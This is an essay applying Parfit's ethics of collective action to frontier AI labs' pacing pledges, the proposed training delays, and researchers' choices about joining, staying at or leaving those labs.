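If Aster and Birch are both racing, either of them makes things worse by slowing down alone. In 1988 Parfit called this kind of position a lower peak. On his later view, Aster should estimate how likely Birch is to slow down. If Aster's choice doesn't affect that chance, Aster should slow down when it is more than one in six. His 1984 view adds only that each ought to persuade the other if it can.

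Aster can do better by offering to slow down from a certain date if Birch does the same. If Birch refuses, both keep racing and the chance of catastrophe stays at 10 per cent. If Birch accepts and keeps its word, the chance falls to 2 per cent. So the offer is worth making however unlikely Birch is to accept. Slowing down unconditionally, by contrast, is worthwhile only if the chance that Birch will slow down too is above one in six.

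But a conditional promise works only if it has the right condition. Anthropic's second promise applies only once every relevant competitor can already show that its models are safe. If Aster and Birch both made that promise while racing each other, neither would ever have to act on it. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building highly general AI first, and to help it instead. A rival can't count on this promise, because it doesn't know which projects OpenAI would recognise as safety-conscious.

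Birch might also accept the offer and then race in secret. In the example, Aster should keep its side of the bargain only if it thinks the chance that Birch is keeping its own is above one in five. Aster's decision therefore depends partly on whether it can verify what Birch is doing. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the arms-control treaties Amodei takes as a model capped missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

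That article also summarises a model of a race between two players, whose outcome depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control, and whether the prize exists. In some versions both players prefer to pause but fear that the other won't. In others the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. A conditional pledge can help when both players prefer to pause, but a laggard that wants to race has no reason to keep one. According to the article, such a laggard changes course if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but having fewer chips doesn't change its course.

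*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that companies give independent evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek a wider agreement. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Outside evaluators can catch problems at Anthropic even if no other company lets them in, so this step involves no coordination problem. It can also make later pledges easier to check.

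OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered the same day. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes him as calling the idea great and saying "we will do the same". Of these cases, this one gives the best evidence that one company can influence another. But Altman added that OpenAI had been discussing the need to pace AI for weeks, so it might have taken a similar step anyway. The pledge has been hard to keep. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

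Some critics doubt that the companies want to coordinate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the industry should not regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. If Karpf is right about the companies' motives, their situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and they need a law that makes all of them slow down. Amodei also wants legislation. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

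### Six weeks and fourteen days

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so that AI systems don't build their successors faster than people can study them. Diario TI reports that he presents Anthropic's own steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

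The direct effects are probably small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near a precipice.

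Häggström may be right that a delay of two or three days is far too little, but it may still be worth doing. Suppose that a year's delay would lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, with each day contributing equally. Two or three days would then save roughly 440,000 to 660,000 lives in expectation. If AI will eventually prevent 50,000 deaths a day, the same delay would also lead to 100,000 to 150,000 deaths. But if a year's delay would lower the risk by only a tenth of a point, two or three days would save only 44,000 to 66,000 lives in expectation, and the delay would do more harm than good. Both of Parfit's views lead to the same conclusion here, because the total is a sum of small effects and each company's delay does some good or harm by itself.

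This assumes that the delay applies to the whole world. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases came before Amodei's announcement, so they don't show whether Google would respond to it. Rivals may also slow down without choosing to. *America First*, a newsletter post, discusses how much new models from outside the United States depend on what American companies have already made public. If they depend on it heavily, American companies could slow their competitors by releasing less, but the post describes this as speculation.

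Amodei rejects a complete pause because, he says, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons depends on what others would do. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Scott Alexander has asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. The question is a good test of anyone who appeals to rivals, because if they answer no, rivals were not their main reason for going ahead.

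Lifland thinks that the United States should pause first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China kept racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. A country can reverse a pause like this, while "if we stop, someone else will do it" sounds like it is about stopping permanently. How much a temporary pause would weaken the American position depends on the size of its lead. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The wait could therefore use up most of a six-month lead, but less than half of a twelve-month one.

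### Joining, staying and leaving

An employee can ask whether leaving would make a difference if she would be replaced, just as a company can ask whether stopping would make a difference if a rival would go ahead. Suppose Irena does pretraining research, and by speeding up her laboratory she raises the chance of catastrophe by ten in a million each year. If she leaves, the laboratory takes three months to find someone equally good, so it loses a quarter of a year's work and the risk falls by 2.5 in a million. Her leaving therefore saves about 20,000 lives in expectation, even though she is entirely replaceable after three months.

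If she moves to the laboratory's safety team instead, pretraining loses the same 2.5 units. Suppose she also does four units more good there than the person who would otherwise have had the job. Moving is then worth 6.5 units, while leaving quietly for a job that has nothing to do with AI is worth 2.5. She could also resign in public and explain why. If this has a one in a thousand chance of bringing about rules that lower the risk by a percentage point, it adds ten units to the 2.5, and she should resign publicly. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it adds only one, and she should move to the safety team. The two options are equal when the chance is one in 2,500.

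Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, made Irena's choice in September 2026 when he left Anthropic before his stock options vested. According to David Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts drew more than 100 million views. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article, credits his resignation with bringing worries about AI safety into the mainstream. Giving up the options probably made him easier to believe. The next person to resign can expect less attention, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show what one more resignation would achieve.

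Amodei writes that he faced a "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and that he decided to because the size of the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI. If he is right, it matters who takes each job, and the claim that someone else would do the work just as dangerously is often false. Someone who accepts this argument has reason to join a laboratory where she would be more careful than the person who would otherwise take the job. She has no such reason if her work would make the models more capable and her care would make no difference to that work.

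New recruits may also influence the companies they turn down. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell its competitors. He says that once a few have done so, the competitors nearly always become more interested in the practice. If it takes three such messages to change a company's mind, each sender who doesn't know how many others have written has about a one in three chance of sending the decisive one, like the customer whose purchase triggers an order for a new crate of chickens. Mowshowitz worries that applicants may praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead the other company. But someone who refuses to work at any of these companies can use the same method by telling Anthropic exactly why she turned it down.

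Staff also know things that outsiders don't. In a 2024 letter that The Hill reported, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that they were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements silenced them. Inside knowledge is a reason to stay only if an employee can use it. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Someone there can therefore stay, see how the company behaves and leave later if she has to, but she can't take back a public resignation.

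Employees who want their company to change also face a coordination problem. Suppose that a hundred researchers could stall a dangerous training run by refusing to work on it, but a smaller group would lose their jobs without stalling it. None of them should refuse alone, but if the run is dangerous enough, all of them should refuse together. Each can safely promise to refuse if ninety-nine others do. In another letter, staff at Google and OpenAI objected that the American government was dividing the companies over military uses of AI by making each fear that the other would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

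One more signature on "Pacing the Frontier" hardly changed the headline, but it gave colleagues some evidence of where others stood. A copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures. An anonymous signature adds to the total but doesn't show which colleagues to approach. In 1984 Parfit could have said that the signatories had reason to sign because of what they did together, but in 1988 he would have asked each of them how much one more name might encourage the rest.

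On Parfit's later view, whether a researcher who stays deserves blame depends on what she intends and has reason to believe. Irena may sincerely think that a worse person would take her place, but her high salary also gives her a motive to believe it. She can test herself by adapting Alexander's question about companies and asking whether she would leave if a more careful researcher were ready to take over her job.
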